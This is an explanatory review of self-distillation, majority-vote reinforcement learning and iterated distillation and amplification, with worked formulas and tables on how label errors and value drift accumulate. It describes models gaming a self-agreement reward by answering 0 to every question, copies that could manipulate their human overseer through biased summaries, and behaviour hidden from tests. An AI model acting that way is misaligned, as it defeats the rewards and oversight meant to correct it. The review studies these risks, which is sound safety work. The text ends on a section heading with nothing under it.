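In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, working as a software agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands, on its own complete attempts, successful or not. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, rose from 44.2% to 47.0%. This is surprising because they sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, and in theory training on such samples should not push the model in any direction on average. The gain is 14 repairs, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, something besides locks and forks contributed to it, perhaps a small mismatch between the probabilities used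 in sampling and those used in training.

*UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its own unfiltered samples lowered its average score over six benchmarks from 67.9% to 67.3%. Its scores on two coding tests rose slightly, by 1.6 points on MBPP and by 0.6 points (one problem out of 164) on HumanEval. Its score on ToolAlpaca, which tests the use of software tools, fell by 5.9 points.

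These models answered by greedy decoding. Tempering and truncation never change which token is most likely, so a perfect copy would have given the same greedy answers as the base model. Every change in these scores must therefore come from imperfect copying, which did about as much harm as good here. Greedy decoding also rules out any benefit from exploring forks, so the small coding gains don't contradict Apple's larger ones. But the small gains do make it less likely that imperfect copying alone produced Apple's.

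The direct test now takes little effort, because Apple has released one of its trained models, *SimpleSD 4B instruct*, and the Qwen model it started from is also public. Anyone can run the two-stage decoder on the original Qwen model and compare its results with the trained model's on new problems.

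## Which errors in self-made labels cancel and which build up

Simple self-distillation trains a model on its own answers without judging which are right. Majority-vote training does judge them, but it relies only on the model's own answers to do so. The model answers each question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Reinforcement learning then makes answers that match the label more likely. There is no answer key, so the label is wrong whenever the most common answer is wrong.

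In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this to the test questions themselves, which is why they called it test-time reinforcement learning. They drew 64 answers to each question for the vote and trained on 32 of them, giving each a reward of 1 if it matched the winning answer and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA.

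Some of this improvement probably came from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH500 problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2%, while the average answer shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 620. Since the limit was 3,072 tokens, the untrained model may often have been cut off before finishing.

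The trained models also beat the votes they started from, which is harder to explain. On AMC, another American mathematics competition, the smaller model's single answers after training were more than 20 points more accurate than its initial majority vote. He and colleagues prove that, as long as the winning answer doesn't change, majority-vote training on a question converges to the answer that won the first vote, much as repeated sharpening does in the 60/40 example. Training on each question separately therefore couldn't beat the initial vote, so training on some questions must have improved the answers to others.

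Zuo and colleagues partly explain this with what they call the "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts give 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 8, 9, 4, 2 and 7. The most common answer, 3, wins the vote, so the three 3s wrongly get a reward and the 7 wrongly gets none. But the other six attempts correctly get none. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were right, yet 92% of the rewards were. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model was wrong about 87% of the time at the start, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing.

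### Rewarding agreement until every answer is the same

On large training sets the gains don't last. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with labels chosen by a vote over 32 answers. On two of the sets, the model's best scores on other tests matched those from training on true answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy matched at first but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while accuracy kept rising with training on true answers. The reward rose sharply as accuracy collapsed. By then the model was writing near-random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

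In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems. Its scores rose, then collapsed after about 500 steps, and by step 846 its final answer to every question was 0. When asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then answered 0. On another problem, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its samples agreed, so they all earned the full reward.

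When the reward comes from a vote among a model's own answers, a model that always answers 0 earns the same full reward as one that solves every problem, and always answering 0 is much easier to learn. He et al. tuned five rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement, and in nearly every setting performance rose and then fell. Even the most stable setting collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

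In He and colleagues' experiments, majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Training on a small set probably stops changing the model once all its answers to each question agree, as *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* suggests for its own small test sets. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same question, so if they all earn the same reward, none becomes more likely. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model can still earn more reward by making its answers more uniform. Zuo and colleagues may have seen few failures because they trained on small test sets.

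The same researchers found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. One is to stop early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak. Another is to train on the easiest third of the problems, which can be identified from the size of the majority, without an answer key. The last is to take all the votes from the model before training starts, so that a later drift towards one answer can't change the labels. None of these corrects a label that was wrong from the start. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to overrule popular wrong answers.

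### Why a wrong label hardly affects its own question

Wrong labels were common in all of these runs, so the early gains still need explaining. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the gains can be explained by looking at the whole batch rather than at single questions. Each question in a batch produces a gradient that raises the probability of answers that scored above that question's average. Training adds up these gradients and updates the parameters once for the whole batch.

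With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. It accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% in two Qwen3 models and 0.83% in Llama-3.2-3B. This measure understates the share because it grows with the square of the step. In terms of distance moved, 0.38% corresponds to about 6%, which is still small. The rest comes from other questions.

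The other labels in a batch can therefore outweigh a wrong one. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base on which the majority was wrong. The majority-vote update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. This helps explain why a small Qwen3 model improved on two other sets of competition problems after He and colleagues trained it on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority votes were wrong. However, Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so that experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears.

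### The formula for misdirection

An update from majority votes can differ from an update from true labels in two ways. It can be shorter or longer in the same direction, which acts much like a change in the learning rate. It can also contain a component at right angles to the true-label update. The misdirection, R, is the length of this component divided by the length of the true-label update.

The formula for R comes from adding arrows. Take B arrows with typical length s and average alignment ρ, where alignment is 1 for arrows that all point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The squared length of their sum has B terms in which an arrow meets itself, each averaging s², and B(B − 1) terms in which two different arrows meet, each averaging ρs². The total is

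Bs² × [1 + (B − 1)ρ]

A hundred unrelated arrows therefore add up to about ten times the length of one, and a hundred identical arrows to a hundred times. Now let ε be the share of questions with wrong labels. There are εB errors, with typical size s_e and alignment ρ_e, and B true-label gradients, with typical size s_g and alignment ρ_g. Dividing the squared length of one sum by that of the other gives

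R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

If the errors are unrelated, ρ_e is zero and R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. If they share a direction, R can't fall below a floor:

R → ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, errors and true-label gradients have the same typical size, and the true-label gradients have an alignment of 0.02. With 256 questions and unrelated errors, R² is 0.3 / 6.1, so R is about 0.22. If the errors instead have an alignment of 0.045, the numerator is 4.4 times larger and R is about 0.47. The table shows other batch sizes.

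| Questions in the batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors | Misdirection, errors with alignment 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.45 |

In a small batch, the two kinds of error look almost alike. At 256 questions, unrelated errors turn the update by about 12 degrees and shared errors by about 25, assuming the update's component along the true-label direction keeps its full length. Doubling the share of wrong labels to 60% would raise the misdirection from unrelated errors only to 0.31, well below what half as many shared errors cause.

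Errors can cancel only if some of the true signal remains. Suppose each 0-or-1 reward flips at random with probability ε. A right answer then gets an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one gets ε, so the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its original size. Flipping 30% of the rewards leaves 40% of the signal, and flipping half leaves none.

### Measurements on five models

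Wilson and colleagues measured how well majority votes work on real gradients. They recorded a compressed gradient for every answer, so they could compute the update any reward would have produced from the same answers. Most of each gradient is specific to its question, so even two true-label updates from different questions agree only partly. The fair test is therefore whether a majority-vote update agrees with a true-label update as well as two true-label updates agree with each other.

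The table gives the cosines, which are 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The last column estimates the cosine between the average updates, with the noise from the choice of questions removed.

| Model | Two true-label updates | Majority vote and true labels | Noise removed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
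| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

On average, majority votes pushed each model in nearly the same direction as an answer key would have. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For the smaller Llama model, the interval includes a cosine of 0.92, or an angle of 23 degrees.

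The errors also behaved as the theory requires. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the true-label gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as gradients from a random reward.

These comparisons left out questions on which the answers were all right or all wrong, because true labels give no gradient there, though majority-vote labels often do. When the team included all 256 questions in the Qwen3-4B batch, the noise-corrected cosine hardly changed, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. So the average direction may be right even when a particular update contains a lot of extra movement.

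The most convincing experiment changed the pattern of the errors but kept their number the same. Using the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the researchers first flipped some of the true rewards at random. They then flipped the same share by applying one rule to every question, which marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. The table gives the noise-corrected cosine with the true-label update.

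| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The shared-rule errors had alignments between 0.042 and 0.048, the range used in the worked example. At a 30% error rate, they turned the update slightly away from the true-label direction, while random flips at the same rate did not.

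Experiments by Rahman and colleagues agree only in part. Rahman's team replaced the true answers to randomly chosen questions with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models got worse results when 50% or more were wrong. Each run went through its 2,048 problems about 15 times, so a model had many chances to memorise the wrong answers. The smaller Llama model seems to have done so, since its training reward rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong. Errors that cancel within one batch can still build up when the model trains on the same questions again.

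### The gap that opens over a whole run

The agreement between the two updates holds only for a given model at a given step. Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on either majority votes or true labels. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority votes and by 26.2 with true labels. But the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority votes, compared with 84.5% with true labels. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give on the first attempt the answer it would otherwise have reached by vote, as the sharpening account predicts.

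It did more than that on some problems. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard problems outside the training set. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of these, or about 20%. When the team compared two sets of samples from the same model, only about 7% changed from wrong to right. The corrections after training must have come from training on other questions. In that respect, majority-vote training resembles noise removal in regression, because its shared parameters average out unrelated mistakes.

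Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap with true labels, so unrelated errors within a batch are probably not the cause. A small error that repeats from step to step may contribute. The average cosine similarity between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true-label gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would have, even over the nine steps the team measured.

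Collapse may be an extreme case of the same effect. Suppose 0 happens to win the vote on a few questions. Those labels are wrong in the same way, so their gradients add up and make 0 more likely on every question, and 0 then wins more votes in the next batch. This explanation fits the formula, but the study's runs can't confirm it because they lasted only 26 steps and the collapses came after hundreds.

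Keeping the original model's votes would block this feedback, but it would also lose part of the update that true labels would give. Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20 the original model's labels were almost as accurate as fresh ones (right on 33% of questions, compared with 35%), yet they produced only 63% of the true-label update, while fresh votes produced 98%.

### What shared errors imply for values

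Wilson and colleagues studied mathematics, so any conclusion about a model's values is an inference from their results. A trait such as flattery or caution appears across many different prompts. If the labels are biased towards it, the bias is much the same each time, so it resembles the shared rule more than the random flips, and averaging over a larger batch shouldn't remove it.

Labels can favour or penalise a trait only if it varies between answers to the same prompt and is related to the reward. If a model flatters in every sample, the labels don't push it to flatter more or less. But if answers that express doubt match the majority 50% of the time, and confident ones 60%, the doubtful answers score a tenth of a point lower on average, on every question, even though nobody meant to penalise doubt. The rewards that Wilson and colleagues tested for comparison give some support for this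 worry. One that directly favoured confident answers had a noise-corrected cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 with true labels in the Qwen models, after they controlled for length, but only 0.76 to 0.79 in the Llama models.

A shared error can also be small. The team tested a learned reward model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Its errors were strongly aligned, at 0.054, but its noise-corrected cosine with true labels was still 0.98. In the formula, the floor depends on the size of the errors as well as their alignment.

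*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct evidence on traits. Majority-vote training on harmful requests mostly strengthened whichever of refusal or compliance was already more common, while training on mathematics alone usually changed little. These results fit both conditions, because a vote on the answer to a mathematics problem seldom depends on whether the model would refuse a harmful request.

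Drawing more samples for each vote wouldn't correct a preference that the samples share. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the chance variation in a limited number of votes from the lasting bias in the model's true majority answer. Training methods can reduce the effects of chance variation, but the bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

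## What amplification-and-distillation schemes ask of the distillation step

Shared errors are a particular concern for safety proposals that repeatedly make a model temporarily more capable and then distil the result. The best known is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which Paul Christiano developed in the 2010s while he was a researcher at OpenAI.

### The loop

Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explains the scheme with the example of a personal assistant. A human overseer, H, trains a model, A₀, to do an assistant's work as H would do it. A₀ is no smarter than H, but it is faster, and H can run many copies. H might have one copy schedule meetings, another order lunch and another balance the client's budget, then combine the results into better decisions than H could make alone. A new model, A₁, learns to reproduce the decisions of this amplified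 system quickly and without help. H then works with copies of A₁, and the cycle repeats:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

IDA is meant to avoid a trade-off between imitating people and maximising a measure of long-term success. A model that imitates people stays within the range of known human behaviour but can't exceed human ability. A model that maximises the measure can exceed human ability, but the measure will only approximate what people want, and a small error in it could be disastrous. IDA tries to get the extra ability from amplification, so that training can stay close to imitation.

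*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as a proof of concept for amplification and distillation. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win. These outputs guide 1,600 steps of search, which usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network then learns to predict the result of the search, which makes the next search stronger.

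But Go has rules that determine who won, so a misjudged position eventually leads to a loss that training can correct. In IDA the goal is only implicit in how the human divides up questions and combines the answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call this lack of an external objective the key difference. The human's decisions are therefore the main outside signal in the loop, and there is no final score to check them against.

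### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model received a rule that rearranges up to 64 items and had to predict where an item ends up after k applications. Applying the rule 20 times is the same as applying it 10 times and then 10 more, so the model answered the two smaller questions, and the combined answer became its training target for the larger one. A short program replaced the human who divides up the questions, and a second network learned to imitate that program.

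The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. With this extra computation, it needed far less outside input, between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that divides questions, compared with tens of millions of correct answers in ordinary training.

Unlike many of the self-distilled image classifiers, the student was always less accurate than its teacher. The loop still made progress because the next amplified system could answer harder questions than the student could alone. The loop only works if distillation loses less than amplification gains. Suppose each student misses 1% of the questions its teacher answers correctly, and each question depends on two answers from the level below. Accuracy is then 99% at the first level, 97% (0.99³) at the second, and 73% (0.99³¹) at the fifth,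 which covers 32 to 63 applications of the rule. The real runs avoided this decline, probably because the puzzles had exact answers and the network could keep training until its errors became very rare.

The experiments show that the loop can be stable without an external objective. As the paper acknowledges, they don't show whether people can divide messy real questions into parts. They also give no evidence on whether values survive the loop, because the puzzles involved no value judgements and the program always divided questions correctly.

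### Why each step might preserve alignment

Cotra lists three conditions that seem necessary, though probably not sufficient. Distillation must produce a faster agent that behaves as its overseer would, without adding harmful aims or losing anything important that the overseer values. Amplification must not add harmful aims either. At least some people must be able to solve arbitrarily hard problems given enough time and enough capable assistants.

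The argument for amplification is that each copy keeps acting as a human assistant would, so the team should share the human's aims. Christiano doesn't claim that well-meaning parts always make a well-meaning whole. Replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique, *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), he argues that harmful aims result from "specific optimization pressures". He plans to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He therefore wouldn't use AlphaGo Zero's search to pursue a goal in the real world, but he thinks letting a well-meaning model think for longer might make it both smarter and better aligned.

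Christiano's main defence against gradual drift is corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he uses the word broadly, for an AI that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents with slightly wrong preferences would want to pass those preferences on to their successors, but a corrigible agent would want its successors to share the overseer's preferences, even if it had an imperfect idea of what they were. Small errors should therefore shrink over time, whereas without corrigibility a small error could be enough to make the process fail.

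If this is right, distillation doesn't have to copy every value exactly. It only has to keep the student corrigible enough for later rounds to fix the errors, but the scheme then depends heavily on corrigibility. In 2017, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually produce well-meaning versions of the best reinforcement learners of a common type.

### Whether "preserving alignment" means anything

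Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, objects that alignment depends on what a system does and what powers it has. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. IDA requires Aₙ₊₁ to behave well on harder tasks and with more power than Aₙ had, and showing that it behaves well on Aₙ's tasks with Aₙ's powers doesn't establish this.

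Armstrong has no real objection to the distillation step and regards whether it works as an empirical question. This seems too generous, because training examples determine what the student does on familiar tasks, but how it generalises to new ones depends partly on how the distillation works.

He also worries about manipulation. In later rounds H can't understand the problem unaided and relies on summaries written by copies of the model. A bias common to all the copies would be enough to steer H, even if the copies never colluded. Selection could make this worse if H runs several copies and stops at the first acceptable plan. Each student then learns from whatever won H's approval fastest, and after a few rounds the models may become very good at persuading H.

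Wei Dai, a frequent commentator on Christiano's work, replied that Armstrong had overlooked corrigibility. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong answered that, except in a few simple cases, a strong form of corrigibility requires working out what humans value. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* criticizes the ravine picture differently, treating it as an abstract description of engineers who test a design, find problems and fix them. On that reading, the process corrects only the errors that somebody can find. Corrigibility is a reasonable answer to drift that the overseer or the model can notice, but a much weaker answer to bias in the summaries the overseer would use to notice it.

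### How exact the imitation has to be

Yudkowsky finds exact imitation interesting because an exact copy of a good person would be just as good, but he asks how quickly that guarantee weakens as the copy becomes less exact. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he argues that the kind of error matters more than its size. A copy of Christiano whose only flaw was an IQ five points lower would be fairly safe, but one that merely passed for a person under human examination could have any fault that the examiners couldn't detect.

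His example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes but also manipulates the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals. A test of how well it solves cubes won't reveal the transmissions. Distillation has a similar weakness. Its loss is an average over many tokens, so a student can match its teacher closely on average and still behave very differently on a few rare prompts.

Yudkowsky adds that accurate imitation may require more ability than the original has. To imitate a pocket calculator without paper, a person would need all of the calculator's abilities on top of their own. A model that could imitate people precisely might therefore be dangerously capable, and the developers would have to trust it before the scheme began.

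Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible but says his approach doesn't depend on it. He hopes to train imperfect imitators that make many mistakes but have no harmful aims. This requires a smarter overseer with insight into the student's internal reasoning, and methods for finding situations where the student would behave worst. If either turned out to be impossible, he writes, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". The two therefore agree that matching a teacher's outputs can't by itself guarantee that the student has the teacher's values.

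Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including ones by Yudkowsky and by Christiano himself, and argue that each one fails. But their conclusion concerns imitation of humans, whereas IDA's later students imitate teams of humans and AI systems, which may behave in ways that no human does.

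Christiano also invited criticism directly. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and listed several ways it might fail:

- Some important kinds of thinking may be too large to learn safely from a person and also impossible to divide into parts.
- Amplification may turn out to need the deeper theory of thinking that the scheme was supposed to do without.
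- Amplification may magnify some errors or harmful aims in ways that are hard to control.
- Corrigibility may be incoherent or hard to learn, may not protect against errors as hoped, or may not survive amplification.
- Guarantees about a model's worst behaviour may be impossible.
- An overseer may be unable to tell what a model is doing, even if amplification works well.

Half of the money went to Wei Dai, for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Another $3,000 went to Eric Langlois, who argued that showing each copy only a little of the input might protect the individual copies but not the system they form. Some critics doubt that the scheme would produce very capable systems at all. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, rejects its algorithms for this reason, but still sees promise in building agents that act only in ways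 their supervisors would approve of.

### Context distillation

Current language models allow a simpler version of the loop, in which the amplification is just extra text in the prompt. Context distillation trains a model to behave without that text as it does with it. Askell and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and used it to instil traits. They had a prompt that made a model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but it took up space and computing power in every conversation, so they trained the model to give the same probabilities without it. Contractors who talked to the models noticed a small loss of quality. The paper suggests that repeating the process might give a model something like a long-term memory or "pseudo-identity".

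To write down the loss, let x be the user's prompt, c the extra text and y the answer. At each token, P is the teacher's set of probabilities given x, c and the answer so far. Q is the student's, given only x and the answer so far. The two common versions are

off-policy loss = average of KL(P‖Q) over the tokens of a y written by the teacher

on-policy loss = average of KL(Q‖P) over the tokens of a y written by the student

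where KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) under P. Strictly, only the source of y makes training on-policy or off-policy, as *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) makes clear, and developers can choose either divergence in both cases. If c is empty, the teacher and student are identical and the loss is zero, which is the fixed point of naive self-training again. Everything the student learns on average comes from c.

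The source of y matters because off-policy training doesn't teach a student how to continue after its own mistakes. Once it writes something the teacher wouldn't have written, it is continuing from text unlike its training data. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes on-policy training as a remedy, since the teacher can then correct the student where it goes wrong.

The direction of the divergence affects which changes in a trait are penalised most. Suppose the teacher, P, admits doubt in 10% of its answers and the student, Q, does so in only 0.1%. KL(P‖Q) is 0.37 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.10. If instead the teacher flatters the user in 0.1% of answers and the student in 10%, the two values swap. The usual on-policy loss, KL(Q‖P), therefore penalises a new habit more than a lost one. A student that can match its teacher exactly will reach zero under either loss, so the direction matters only when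 training falls short of an exact match.

To save computation, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) calculates the divergence over only the tokens that the student ranks highest. This common shortcut could make lost habits harder to recover. If the student has almost stopped using the word that begins an admission of doubt, that word may no longer have its own term in the loss.

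### The methods of 2026 and their gains

In 2026 several teams made on-policy context distillation a general training method. Their methods differ mainly in what the teacher sees. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher either a verified solution or feedback on the student's attempt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives it an expert's demonstration. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives it either lessons a model has drawn from its own past solutions or an optimised system prompt.

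Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy than their baselines on mathematics, text-based games and specialised tasks, with less damage to the model's other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their method taught new tasks better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of demonstrations and caused much less forgetting. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. Hübotter and colleagues found that their method avoided severe forgetting and that the teacher improved during training.

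The gains from Shenfeld and colleagues' method looked smaller when another team used it as a baseline. *Self-Distillation Zero* reports that, over eight mathematics and coding tests, the method raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 49.8% to 51.2% and that of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from 41.1% to 43.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 50.0% and 42.4%. The paper's own method reached 60.3% and 51.5%, but most of that improvement came before distillation, when the models trained on their successful revisions of failed answers. Distillation added only 2.7 and 1.2 points, although it also cut the length of the answers roughly in half.

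When the team replaced the teacher with the improved student and continued, performance rose by at least another 3%. This is close to a second iteration of IDA, with an answer key in place of the human. These results all concern abilities, and a method that preserves a model's abilities won't necessarily preserve its values.

The methods also differ in whether the teacher changes. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the original model. Hübotter and colleagues use the current model with extra context. Training doesn't adjust the teacher directly, because the teacher could then drift towards the student and ignore the context, as *DemoPSD* (2026) explains. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses a running average of the student, which changes more slowly. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in 2018, averaging over about 1,000 batches to keep their loop stable.

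Whether the teacher stays frozen or is replaced each round could matter for traits. Suppose the extra context happens to raise the log-odds of flattery by a fixed amount, b. With a frozen teacher, the student's log-odds rise by b in total, however long training continues. If each new student becomes the next teacher and the context has the same effect every time, the log-odds rise by b in every round.

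### Distilling a disagreement

The explanations of self-distillation predict different effects on an amplified system's judgements, most clearly on contested questions such as how to weigh an animal's suffering against a person's convenience. Suppose 70% of the system's copies of the model give answer A and 30% give answer B. A perfect student trained on the copies' individual answers would keep the 70/30 split.

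But an amplified system may produce a single verdict. If 11 copies vote independently, A wins 92% of the time, so a student that faithfully reproduces the verdicts answers B only 8% of the time. When 11 copies of that student vote in the next round, B wins less than 0.01% of the time. Voting causes this sharpening even though the distillation is perfect in both rounds, and distillation passes it on to the next model.

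If the question had a right answer and it was A, this would be an improvement. On a contested question, it removes a view that nearly a third of the copies held. Including the case for B in the verdict would avoid this, as would training on the full spread of opinions. In IDA, H can combine answers without counting votes, so the outcome depends heavily on H. Armstrong feared that H would resolve conflicts between values by personal choice, and that whole areas of human value could disappear because H rejected them or didn't think of them at the time.

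Noise removal would act on rare judgements instead. It should help when one copy misreads a question, because the mistake has no pattern for the student to learn. But suppose an amplified system usually advises doctors to follow a patient's wishes, but in one case in 500 finds a good reason not to. A student that learns the general rule and misses the exceptions will still agree with its teacher 99.8% of the time. As with the weak directions in ridge regression, nothing in the procedure distinguishes a valuable exception from an error. The risk of losing such exceptions is probably greater for a student that starts from random parameters than for one that starts from the teacher's.

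Using several copies of a model protects less against failure when the copies share errors. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, points out that if a model misbehaves 1% of the time and any failure spoils the result, a chain of ten decisions fails 9.6% of the time. If three copies make each decision by majority vote and fail independently, the failure rate for a single decision falls from 1% to 0.03%. If a tenth of the failures come from a weakness that all the copies share, the rate falls only to about 0.12%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.1%. Copies of the same model are especially likely to share weaknesses, and H could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

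### Fifty rounds

Small changes in each round can add up to large ones. The second column of the table below shows a desirable property, such as the share of situations in which a model accepts correction, if each round preserves 99% of what remains. The third column shows the same property if amplification also restores 5% of what is missing after each distillation. The last column shows an undesirable trait that starts at 1% and whose odds rise by 10% per round.

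| Rounds | Property, 99% kept each round | Property, with 5% of the loss restored | Trait, odds up 10% each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 2.6% |
| 25 | 78% | 87% | 9.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 85% | 54% |
| 100 | 37% | 84% | 99% |

The 61% figure is 0.99⁵⁰, which assumes that each round loses a fresh 1% of the remaining property and that nothing restores it. If distillation failed in the same 1% of situations every time, the property would stay at 99%. The column with restoration is a simple version of Christiano's ravine. Even a weak correction stops the decline at about 84%, because there is more to restore as the losses grow. But the correction has to apply to the property in question, and a bias that neither H nor the copies notice would not be corrected.

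The growing trait starts at odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, gives roughly 1.19 to 1, which is 54%. This assumes that each student becomes the next teacher, the upward push stays the same, and nothing opposes it. If a frozen teacher raised the odds by 10% only once, the trait would stop at 1.1%. If another part of each round cut the odds by 10%, the trait would stay at about 1% or fall slightly.

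Growth of this kind would be easy to miss at first. Testers would need more than 160,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the first round's rise from 1% to 1.1% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the difference between the original model and the tenth would take only about 1,100 answers from each.

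## The case that distillation loses traits

A distillation loss compares the student with its teacher only on the training text. The student's behavior on other text depends on its starting parameters and on how training happens to change them. A trait that rarely appears in the training text, such as refusing dangerous requests, can therefore disappear without raising the loss.

### Where the training data don't reach

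A model with two parameters shows how this works. Suppose the log-odds that it complies with a request are a if the request is harmless and a + b if it is harmful. With a = 2 and b = −5, it complies with 88% of harmless requests and 5% of harmful ones. The model then trains only on harmless requests, learning from a teacher that complies with 98% of them, so a rises to 4. Because b has no effect on harmless requests, it stays at −5. But compliance with harmful requests also depends on a, so it rises from 5% to 27%.

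A fresh student, starting with a and b at 0, also reaches a = 4. Its b stays at 0, so it complies with 98% of harmful requests. The two students fit the training data equally well, but the fresh one never acquired the trait that the other partly kept. Losing a trait this way is bad if the trait is refusal, but useful if it is a dangerous skill.

The student's starting parameters matter even for traits that the training data cover. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that common on-policy losses adjust each token's score in proportion to the probability the student already gives that token. Suppose the teacher expresses doubt 10% of the time at some point in an answer. A student that does so 2% of the time gets a push towards doubt about seven times as strong as one that does so 0.1% of the time, even though the second student is further from the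 teacher's rate. This makes it hard to restore a habit that the student has almost lost.

### How an informed teacher suppresses doubt

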